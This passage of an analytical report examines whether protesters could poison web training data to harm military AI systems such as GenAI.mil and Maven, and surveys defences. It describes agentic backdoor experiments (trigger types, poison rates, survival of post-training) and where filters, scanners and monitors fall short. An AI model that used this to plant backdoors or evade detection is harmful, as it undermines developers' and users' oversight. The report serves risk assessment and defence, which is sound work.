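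A military vision system may learn partly from the web if its developer starts with a general model trained on web pictures and then fine-tunes it on military ones. Carlini and colleagues poisoned a general model of this type but did not test whether the errors would survive fine-tuning on satellite images.

Errors in perception could have the worst consequences, since a wrongly labelled object may become a target. People can review the labels before anyone acts on them, and they also judge the model by experience. When Project Maven sent its first models to Somalia in 2017, special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them, according to Lawfare's history of the programme. They came to use later versions that were better at spotting people and vehicles. Nobody had poisoned the early models, but the episode suggests that troops will soon stop using an obviously bad model,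 so making a model worse overall is a poor way to cause battlefield errors. A rare mistake in an otherwise reliable model would be harder to notice.

### Tools that search open sources

Some military tools search the web each time someone asks a question. When GenAI.mil opened, the War Department (2025) advertised its version of Gemini as "web-grounded against Google Search", meaning that it checks answers against search results, to reduce invented answers. A defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and for "scraping certain sources", while ChatGPT was better for working with text.

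Searching the web can reduce the risk, because a correct page can override a false claim that the model learned in training. But any tool that reads the open web is also exposed to retrieval manipulation.

AI systems can also search an organisation's internal documents. In June 2026 the Pentagon began moving the data from GAMECHANGER, its search engine for defence policy, into GenAI.mil. An assistant that answers questions about leave or procurement from the department's own documents, which the public can't edit, depends much less on the web.

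Analysts are the main safeguard for open-source work, but they may be less independent of the AI than they seem. Hershkovitz points out that people and AI systems now learn from many of the same public sources, including Wikipedia, and may reason from the same corrupted information. Checking a suspicious answer against the page it came from will appear to confirm it, whereas a satellite picture or an intercepted message provides an independent check.

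### Other countries

Several NATO allies use Maven, according to CSIS. Poland signed a $300 million contract with Palantir in December 2026 to bring the company's software into every branch of its armed forces (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*). Palantir says its software works with many language models, so allies that buy it may not all use the same one.

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write in *The Data Is the Target* that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI to support military decisions. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries that use AI in targeting. A country's use of such a system doesn't show what data the system was trained on. A Russian or Chinese model may have been trained on a different part of the web, in different languages, so English-language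 protest posts might have little effect on it.

Some armed forces may not need a contract to use commercial AI models. Bresnick and Probasco note reports that Iran used such models to find and target American bases. A military that does this gets the civilian product, including whatever the model learned from the web, without the Pentagon's additional testing.

### Military versions of commercial models

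The risk of poisoning from the public web depends largely on an assistant's base model, the pretrained model it is built on. If the Pentagon's ChatGPT Mil shares a base model with the civilian ChatGPT, anything the civilian model learned from poisoned pages in pretraining is in the military version too, at least until someone trains it further.

The public announcements do not settle this. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced "a custom version of ChatGPT" without describing its base model or training data. The defence official who spoke to Nextgov said the military product was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". This more likely means a separate copy on separate servers than a separately trained model, because the official was explaining why sensitive information can't go into the commercial service and had just described building a separate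 environment for it.

Other evidence points to a shared base model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that the department would adopt commercial models, customise them with its own data and build its own tools where necessary. Work on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive information began in February 2026, and OpenAI at one point expected to deliver it in early July. A former official told Nextgov that preparing such models meant finding computing power, keeping track of users, compiling the data the model would use and passing security tests, none of which is pretraining. Training a second frontier model from scratch for one customer would be expensive, and the model would soon fall behind the company's civilian products. A shared base model is therefore the reasonable assumption, though it remains an inference.

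It is also unclear whether customisation means giving an unchanged model some documents and instructions or fine-tuning its weights. DefenseScoop's reference to "military-tuned frontier AI models" suggests that at least some models get further training. Tuning on clean military data might weaken the effect of poisoning without reliably removing it, as with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

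One reported difference between the military and public models is in their safeguards. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI, the company then behind Grok, had agreed to remove theirs for use in the military's unclassified systems. OpenAI's announcement a week earlier described safeguards "at the model and platform level", so the removal may have been partial. If a company removes safeguards by changing post-training, the military model goes through a different version of the stage that removed most of the false beliefs in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. Testing the public chatbot may then not show how the military one behaves.

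The companies have been more open about whether their models learn from military users' data. OpenAI says it does not use data from GenAI.mil to train its public or commercial models. This keeps military information from leaking through the civilian product, but does not affect what the model had already learned from the public.

### What accreditation and testing cover

All the tools on GenAI.mil are accredited for Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle sensitive but unclassified information. Levels 6 and 7 cover classified work. In May 2026 eight companies agreed to provide AI for those higher levels, although DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish which of them already had full authorisation. Vincent explains that the Impact Levels apply to the cloud environments that store and process data. They do not cover what a model learned from, so a model full of falsehoods could run in an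 environment that met every requirement.

The security tests that officials have described publicly also focus on the environment. While one defence agency builds it, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. The Pentagon may well run undisclosed tests for poisoned behaviour.

Hershkovitz argues that governments and armed forces increasingly rely on data and models they do not fully control. He recommends checking provenance while developers assemble datasets and build models, as well as when an agency installs the result. This is persuasive for general assistants because, if the base model is shared, the Pentagon inherits the developer's choices about which web pages to trust and cannot change them by securing its servers.

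People who worry about commercial AI in the military often have in mind dangers that don't come from people posting on the web. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, mainly fears that staff will grow careless and put too much information into chatbots. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was concerned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or deliberately gave false answers, according to Fortune (2026).

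The main reason for reassurance is that the models that learned most from the web mostly draft documents, while those that identify objects in pictures usually learned from specialised data. Maven's language model is the important exception, because it was pretrained on web data and has some influence over targets. In a March 2026 memo reported by Bloomberg (2026), the Pentagon promised that making Maven a permanent programme would allow "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but this promise does not show how Maven performs in tests.

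That leaves human review as a safeguard. An officer considers Maven's recommendations and either authorises a strike or passes it up for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity. Critics cited by Tech Brew think this review is becoming a rubber stamp. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long each review took, because many teams were presumably working at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. But there are also far fewer people to review targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

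CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but the figures it cites measure speed and staffing, not how often reviewers catch mistakes. A reviewer can check an image label against the picture fairly quickly, but checking a language model's summary means going back to the reports behind it, which takes much of the time the model was supposed to save.

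## Whether poisoning can be aimed at one customer

If the Pentagon's assistants share a base model with civilian products, poisoning that model in pretraining affects all of them. The fourth premise requires the harm to fall on the military customer in particular, so protesters need a change that affects an army and leaves most other people alone. A campaign could damage the model and still hurt the military no more than anyone else.

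How precisely an attacker can target one customer depends on the kind of poisoning. General degradation affects every user, and a false belief affects anyone who asks about its subject. Only conditional behaviour, such as a backdoor, could in principle be limited to one user.

### A model that gets worse for everyone

If protesters made a widely used base model noticeably worse, hospitals would be among the bystanders affected. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that clinical researchers often use an existing pretrained model to extract information from health records or summarise doctors' notes, partly because pretraining their own would need so much computing power. A weakness in the shared model could carry over into the tools they build on it. Schools, small charities and many protesters also use the same commercial chatbots.

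The damage could also spread to models that nobody meant to target. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects in the large model can pass unnoticed to every model distilled from it.

The military has more ways to avoid a poisoned model than most of these users. ChatGPT Mil went through months of security testing before its release, according to Defense One. The tests that officials have described mainly concern the computing environment and might not reveal a poisoned model. But if a military version comes out months after the civilian one, civilians will encounter an obviously bad model first.

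The Pentagon can also change models. GenAI.mil offers three companies' products, so users can now get "a first, second and third opinion", as the Air Force's Personnel Center puts it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By September, roughly six months after labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the department had moved about 90% of its AI work on classified systems away from the company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave that figure in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said the work on Maven had moved months earlier, and his remarks suggest that its users now have ChatGPT and Grok. He also said that, regardless of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because it might have fallen behind its competitors. Poisoning that made a model worse would be one way for that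 to happen.

Six months is a long time to spend switching models during a war, and the Pentagon knew why it was switching. If a model were poisoned, the Pentagon might have no warning that it needed to switch. Still, an army with several suppliers under contract can drop a bad model more easily than a hospital that has built its software around a single model.

Protesters could try to stop the army from switching to an unaffected supplier by poisoning data that every supplier uses. This is plausible. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture* describes today's models as sharing much of their pretraining data, along with similar designs and training methods, so different models may have the same weaknesses. But poison that reached every supplier would also reach their civilian customers, so protesters would harm more bystanders as they left the army fewer alternatives.

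Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are sceptical of the usual comparison between shared algorithms and a field planted with a single crop. They argue that a system combining several algorithms can do at least as well as using those algorithms separately, and often better. This suggests that comparing several models' answers can be a safeguard for the Pentagon if the models don't share a fault, but a user who asks only Gemini through the portal gets no protection from the other two models.

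A general decline in model quality might even harm the military less than it harms civilians, because users who get less out of a model have less to lose when it gets worse. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, which lacked many of the connections that make the models productive. This is one person's impression.

### A false belief about a weapons maker

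Suppose protesters poisoned training data so that a model described a particular weapons maker's products as unreliable. This would affect fewer bystanders, because people who never asked about the company would notice nothing. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of poisoning changes a model "globally", for any user who asks about the subject. Those users would include journalists, investors, students and job applicants, along with a few procurement officers.

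The procurement officer is probably the hardest user to mislead. A military buyer has experience with the equipment, as well as test results and maintenance records to give the model, while a student may have only the model's answer. The planted belief about the company would therefore mislead the public more than it misled the military, the company's main customer.

Even a buyer who believed it might choose a competitor. One pair tested by Graf and colleagues was Boeing and Airbus, which both sell military aircraft, and the poison taught models to favour one over the other. Such a preference moves an order from one arms manufacturer to another, which is not what most opponents of the arms trade want.

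Poisoning could also backfire on the protesters, because campaigners who research the arms industry use chatbots too. If they repeated a planted falsehood that the company could easily disprove, their accurate criticisms would become less credible.

### Faults that appear only under a condition

A backdoor would avoid these problems if its trigger appeared only in the target's work. The closest test is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which examined whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action on a user's computer, and whether the behaviour would survive clean post-training.

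Researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works by typing commands. They tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, and ordinary text from the target's environment, which the user's own request would contain. The second kind is more worrying for a closed system because nobody outside has to deliver the trigger.

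The researchers trained each poisoned model three times and tested it on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt if any attempt showed the planted behaviour. The table gives the averages after all post-training, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Prompts, ordinary text | Single attempts, ordinary text | Prompts, rare string | Single attempts, rare string |
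|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Counting a prompt as successful if any of 32 attempts works is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, since an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times. The single-attempt figures are a better guide to how likely the trigger is to work on one occasion. In the largest model, ordinary text set off the behaviour about half the time, and the rare string did so less than one time in 50.

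The rare-string successes were also concentrated on a few prompts. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. Whether the backdoor worked therefore depended heavily on the rest of the prompt, which an outsider cannot control.

Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, no poisoned model of any size showed the planted behaviour on a standard set of command-line tasks.

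This is strong evidence that a conditional fault can pass from pretraining data into a working agent. It removes one reason for dismissing the danger, the belief that post-training would eliminate any poisoned behavior more complicated than producing gibberish.

### Half a million documents

The backdoor needed far more poison than the widely reported 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. In these experiments, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the training data, so the main poisoning rate of 0.1% means roughly 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many. These documents were shorter, but they still totaled 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents.

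Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents. The planted behaviour never appeared after post-training in five runs, which covered all three model sizes and included both kinds of trigger.

With 2,500 poisoned documents, a poison rate of 0.0005%, the largest model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents the figure was only 0.8%, but each result comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably chance. The behaviour never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor had survived. In the two smaller models, 2,500 documents with the ordinary-text trigger had no measurable effect after post-training.

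Getting half a million documents into the training data would be a huge task for volunteers. They would have to try about 380 million randomly chosen pages using the method of Graf and colleagues, or more than 8,000 for each of r/poisonai's 46,000 followers. They could automate some of this work, but posting on that scale would be hard to hide.

A commercial model might require more. If this kind of backdoor depends on the share of poisoned data, an attacker would need about 50 million poisoned documents for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. If it depends on the number of documents, as the gibberish backdoor does, half a million might be enough. The experiments do not show which is true.

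### From a laboratory agent to a commercial one

The largest model in these experiments was far smaller than commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because the backdoor grew stronger with size and showed no sign of levelling off. They may be right, but three sizes are weak evidence for a forecast, and results at the smaller sizes varied widely from run to run. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for false beliefs, which post-training weakened more in larger models.

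Commercial developers also train their models differently from this experiment, in which the last stage of post-training used only 200 practice tasks. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality data, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

Hu and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, so they did not measure how much would get through a real crawl and the filters that follow. They planted a single fixed response and did not show that poison could teach an agent to adapt its sabotage to the system it was working on, or to write subtly faulty software. They also did not test anything like a military system, which might have further training and tighter restrictions on what an agent can do.

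Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for cases where a hidden fault of this general kind had led to widespread destruction. Researchers had demonstrated the individual steps, but Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of anyone completing the whole sequence. Matsuoka also cautions that success rates from separate experiments may not hold when the steps are combined. The later work by Hu and colleagues combines two of the steps, poisoned pretraining and a working agent, but only in a laboratory.

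### A fault that also reaches civilian contractors

Even if protesters managed to plant a conditional fault intended for the military, civilian contractors could easily trigger it too. GenAI.mil is open to contractors as well as troops and civilian staff, as the War Department announced at its launch. A contractor may also do similar work for civilian clients, using the public version of the same model. The fault would respond to the model's input, regardless of who employs the user or what the work is for.

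In 2022, protesters had trouble aiming at a chosen target even with a much more precise tool than data poisoning. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the programmer who maintained node-ipc, a free component that many other programs use, added code that checked where a computer's internet address was registered. If it was registered in Russia or Belarus, the code wiped the user's files and replaced them with a heart emoji, as Gordon reported in *Russia’s largest bank tells its clients to delay downloading software updates* (2022).

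ITPro's *Open source dev attacked for spreading data-wiping 'protestware'* describes two people who said they were bystanders. A school student complained of a wiped hard drive, and someone claiming to work for an American charity reported losing thousands of messages about human rights abuses from servers in Belarus. Neither account is confirmed. The post about the charity later disappeared, and Gordon found that no organisation had come forward to support it. Even if both accounts are false, the sabotage could have harmed bystanders. The Open Source Initiative's *Open source ‘protestware’ harms Open Source* called it indiscriminate because it could hit even people working against the invasion if their connection appeared to come from Russia.

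The code in node-ipc applied an exact rule that its author had written and could read. A model learns its trigger condition from examples, so the boundary is much less clear. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, measured partway through post-training, the backdoor responded to 92.2% of prompts containing variants of the ordinary trigger text that were in the poisoned documents, and to 92.0% of prompts containing variants that were not. This makes the backdoor more likely to reach its target, but it also means that the attacker cannot list in advance everything that will set it off. The paper does not report a test with similar text from other organisations, which would be the most useful result for someone worried about contractors.

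Small error rates matter too, because bystanders vastly outnumber the target. In the worst case that Hu and colleagues measured with the rare-string backdoor, the planted behaviour appeared in 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The rate with the trigger was 1.8% in the largest model. If those rates held in everyday use, and a share s of all requests came from the target and contained the trigger, the target would suffer more faults than everyone else combined only if

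1.8 × s > 0.06 × (1 − s),

which means that s would have to be above about 3%. One army is unlikely to account for that much of a popular model's use. This is a pessimistic calculation, since the rate without the trigger was zero on the standard command-line tasks, and the ordinary-text trigger was far more reliable.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmful backdoor triggers can degrade a model's behaviour in situations the attacker did not target, and gives this as one reason for studying a harmless backdoor. Hu and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but they were not looking for broader changes in the models' behaviour.

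Who suffers most also depends on what an agent is allowed to do. Matsuoka explains that the same fault may produce only a strange answer in a chatbot but destroy files if an agent can delete them. A military office that restricts and monitors its agents might suffer little harm, while a small contractor whose agent has access to everything could lose its records.

Matsuoka notes that someone other than the person who planted a backdoor can set it off. Because protesters recruit in public, the developer could learn the trigger and test for it, but a criminal could also learn it and use it against anyone who has the model. The maintainer of node-ipc removed the destructive code soon after it was discovered, but volunteers who poisoned a company's model could not remove the backdoor, even if they saw whom it was hurting.

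## Defences and what each one catches

The fifth premise is that nobody catches the poisoning in time. People can catch it in the data before training, in the finished model, or in the model's behaviour once it is in use. A defence that works well against one kind of poisoning often does little against another.

### Known sources and records of origin

A developer can avoid most strangers' text by training on licensed material. Books, news archives and reference works have editors, and a protester can't add a paragraph to them. But licences cost money, and licensed text is less varied than the web. Licensing also doesn't always keep strangers' text out. Reddit sells AI companies access to its users' posts, and r/poisonai is one of its groups.

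Developers can also keep a database of where each item they collect came from and every later change to it, as *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends. The US National Security Agency wrote that guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Digital signatures would prevent anyone from secretly rewriting the database.

Such a record is most useful once a developer suspects poisoning. If a website turns out to have published poisoned data, the record shows which items came from it, though it cannot show whether a blog post was true. Deleting the post from the dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it, and Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

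For picture lists and Wikipedia snapshots, the NSA adopts the remedies that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including hashes and delayed snapshots. Delayed snapshots depend on editors to catch malicious edits, and the NSA acknowledges that subtle ones can look valid to them.

Neither remedy works for ordinary web pages, so NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer could use a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would exclude a claim invented by a lone protester, but also facts that only one local newspaper reported. It would be less effective against the Pravda network, which spreads its claims across many sites.

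Deduplication, which removes repeated text, takes few resources, and most developers already do it for other reasons. It helps against volunteers who all post the same page. It made no difference in the tests by Graf and colleagues, presumably because it compared whole documents and each planted comment was on a different page. A developer who wanted to use agreement between sources would also have to count the copies before deleting them.

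### Filters and the base-rate problem

Quality filters rarely catch a single planted comment. A filter designed to find poison might do better, but poison is so rare that most of the documents flagged by even a very accurate filter would be clean. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image-generating models, gives this rarity as a reason why large-scale filtering is difficult.

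Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter flags 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These numbers are purely illustrative, and probably generous to the filter. It would flag

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents, and

999,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000,000 clean ones.

That is about 40,000 false alarms for every poisoned document found. At ten seconds per flagged document, one person would need about 15 years of full-time work to check them all, and might not recognise the poisoned ones. The filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 4 million for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

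But the developer could discard all 10 million flagged documents without reading them and lose only 1% of its data. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to install a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. So the base-rate problem makes it hard to discover that an attack has happened, or who was behind it, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a developer from removing the poison. Losing that 1% could still matter, because a filter that flags anything unusual might remove much of the text in rare dialects or on specialist subjects.

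Real filters can be much worse than this. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests two existing filters on poisoned examples in data that developers use to improve benchmark scores. When each filter was allowed to flag at most 5% of clean examples, one caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. In the illustrative dataset, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 2.8% detection rate would discard 50 million clean documents to catch seven poisoned ones. Discarding 5% of the documents at random would catch 12 or 13. The rates might differ for a web crawl, but a filter's accuracy on one kind of poison is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

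Larger attacks require better filters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Their main experiments used about 500,000, so a filter that caught 99% would leave 5,000, twice the number that left a trace of the backdoor in their largest model. Developers have a better chance against a public campaign, because they can collect its material and train a filter on it, as the LightShed team did with Nightshade.

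The NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. This should help against general degradation, which depends on the proportion of data that is poisoned. But later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor worked about equally well regardless of how much clean data surrounded it.

### Comments and page versions

Graf and colleagues proposed several defences against planted comments but did not test them. A developer could remove comments before training or put them through a separate, stricter filter. Where the software recognises comments, removing them would block this route almost completely. But the developer would lose useful discussion, and on a programming forum the users' posts are the main content. Removing comments would also not stop a protester from planting text on their own blog.

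A developer could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, is on 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so changing its default settings could protect a large part of the web.

Another proposed defence is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. This might catch a sudden campaign of poisoned comments on old articles. But a new blog has no earlier version to compare, and popular pages gain harmless comments all the time. The developer would also have to keep and compare old copies of a very large number of pages.

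### Rewriting the training data

Some developers try to improve the quality of web pages by having a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose before training on them. Rewriting can also destroy poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows how much of the poison survived, based on about 250 to 300 pages for each kind.

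| Kind of poison | What the researchers looked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

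These results make sense because paraphrasing changes a page's wording but keeps its meaning, which includes any false claims but not gibberish. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against the gibberish backdoor, which needs the fewest documents, but a weak one against false beliefs. Graf and colleagues did not test this defence on triggers made of ordinary text, like those Hu and colleagues used. Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, since a language model has to process the whole dataset, and that model may add mistakes.

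### Cleaning a finished model

Every assistant already goes through post-training on clean data, so using it as a defence adds no extra step. It removed most of the false beliefs in the experiments by Graf and colleagues, but the backdoors in the experiments by Hu and colleagues remained. Matsuoka concludes from earlier research that ordinary safety training does not reliably clean a model. A more specialised kind of training removed backdoors more effectively without using any knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers showed this only for the models they tested.

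Completely removing a hidden backdoor remains an unsolved problem, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). TrojAI was a research programme on these backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its teams could make a backdoor less effective, but could not be certain that nothing was left.

TrojAI concentrated on finished models because buyers, probably including the Pentagon, often can't see the training data. The teams developed two main ways to search for a backdoor. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. Even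 so, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models.

The programme also found faults that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are in fields, the model may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit that association much like a deliberate trigger. Such an association is a real weakness, but finding one is not evidence of an attack.

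### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 a Microsoft team published a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without needing to know the trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training data. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out phrases that recur, and tests them as triggers. When a phrase is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's answer becomes more predictable and differs from its usual one.

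The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of 13.

Microsoft tested its scanner on backdoors added by fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Poison in pretraining would be a far smaller share of what a model had learned, and the model might not memorise it as well. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) says that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and recommends it as only one of several defences. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who only sends questions to the developer's servers cannot run it.

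Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether their own backdoored model had memorised its poison. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner but not the whole scanner, and the researchers were presenting their own detector. But they also found that their method could strengthen the traces of memorised poison, so it might work well with the scanner.

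One detector compares the suspect model with a trusted one. Researchers train the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts related to the hidden behaviour should stand out. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models and scored the top ten, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. This gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it requires a model known to be clean. If both models had learned from the same poisoned pages, they might not differ on the prompts related to the hidden behaviour.

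### Whether a search needs to know what to look for

Independent comparisons of detection methods are discouraging. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that no method reliably revealed every backdoor. The most successful method tried each trigger on a list of about 24,000, in which the researchers had included the correct one. It found the correct trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that had to construct a trigger themselves never found the correct one, though they did find other phrases that made the model misbehave.

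A blog post about this work, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what harm to look for. Language models have countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, and a search for any conditional behaviour would turn up all of them.

Microsoft says its scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. But for the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner's last step counted security flaws, so the researchers had in effect chosen the harm in advance. An army could do the same, for example by searching for anything that makes an agent delete files, but it would be less likely to find a harm it had not thought of.

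Detectors often do worse when people other than their developers test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates from two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, than their developers had reported. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT misses backdoors and raises false alarms on models that write code. Both teams had rival tools to promote, so their criticism also needs checking.

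None of the searches for triggers can find general degradation or a false belief that appears without one.

### Testing before and after release

Poisoning that makes a model worse in general is the easiest kind to notice. Developers test each new model's programming and reasoning, and are unlikely to release one that is clearly worse than the last. Even if they didn't realise that poison was the cause, withholding the model would protect customers. But tests reveal a planted false belief only if someone asks about its subject.

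Standard tests of ability usually miss a backdoor, but less common tests can show signs of one. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models' scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by between about −7.5 and +10 points. Many of the models also became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, even without the trigger. But the researchers used crude, cheap methods to install the backdoors, and they doubt that anyone would deploy such obviously damaged models.

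A military buyer can also test a model on the tasks it would do in service. An ordinary-text trigger like the one Hu and colleagues studied would probably appear in a realistic trial, and in their largest model it worked about half the time. If an army gave an agent with this kind of trigger a few dozen tasks in an isolated copy of its own systems and recorded every command, it would have a good chance of seeing something wrong. The trial would probably miss a trigger that never appears in ordinary work.

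The NSA advises organisations to keep monitoring a system after they start using it. A sudden change in performance suggests tampering, while a slow decline more likely means that the world has changed since training. Monitoring is useful for systems that keep learning from new data, but less useful against poison from pretraining, which is already in the model when it is first used and so may cause no sudden change.

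### Limits on what a model can do

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent must take a harmful action before anyone is hurt. Under the principle of least privilege, an organisation gives an agent access only to what its task requires. It can also run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict it to an approved list of actions and require a person to confirm risky ones. These measures also help against ordinary mistakes and retrieval manipulation, so they are worth having even if nobody poisons the model.

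They make agents slower and less useful, however, and people may stop reading a long series of routine requests for approval.

Software can do some of the checking. Other AI models can screen an agent's proposed actions, and simple detectors can monitor its internal activity. Matsuoka cites experiments in which such detectors detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%, even when their training examples did not reveal the trigger. But researchers had built the backdoored models for the purpose, and these detectors need access to a model's inner workings.

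NSA recommends combining several distinct models and using the answer on which they agree. This can correct a false sentence in an intelligence summary, which controls on actions can't do. If poison has affected only one of three models, the other two can outvote it. Running three models takes roughly three times as much computing power as running one, and the method fails if they all learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. The Pentagon already has several suppliers, but its staff get this protection only if they compare the models' answers.

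### Official advice and requirements

The NSA guidance is not binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it.

NSA's main suggestion for buyers of finished models, such as the Pentagon, is to consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a developer that had never searched its data could honestly sign it. NSA also says that developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, and this evidence would be more useful than the certificate.

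NSA is stricter about web data, advising organisations not to use a web-crawled dataset they can't check properly until there is some way to establish trust in it. Few organisations could check billions of pages, so following this advice strictly would rule out the usual way of building a language model. But NSA accepts that filtering by the developers of large models is "a best-effort endeavor" and says it can't yet prescribe precise methods.

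NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks gives government and industry a common vocabulary and surveys the known defences. It is voluntary and sets no standard that a model has to pass. Reese and colleagues recommend more formal testing by a dedicated team or certification body before organisations use AI models in critical systems.

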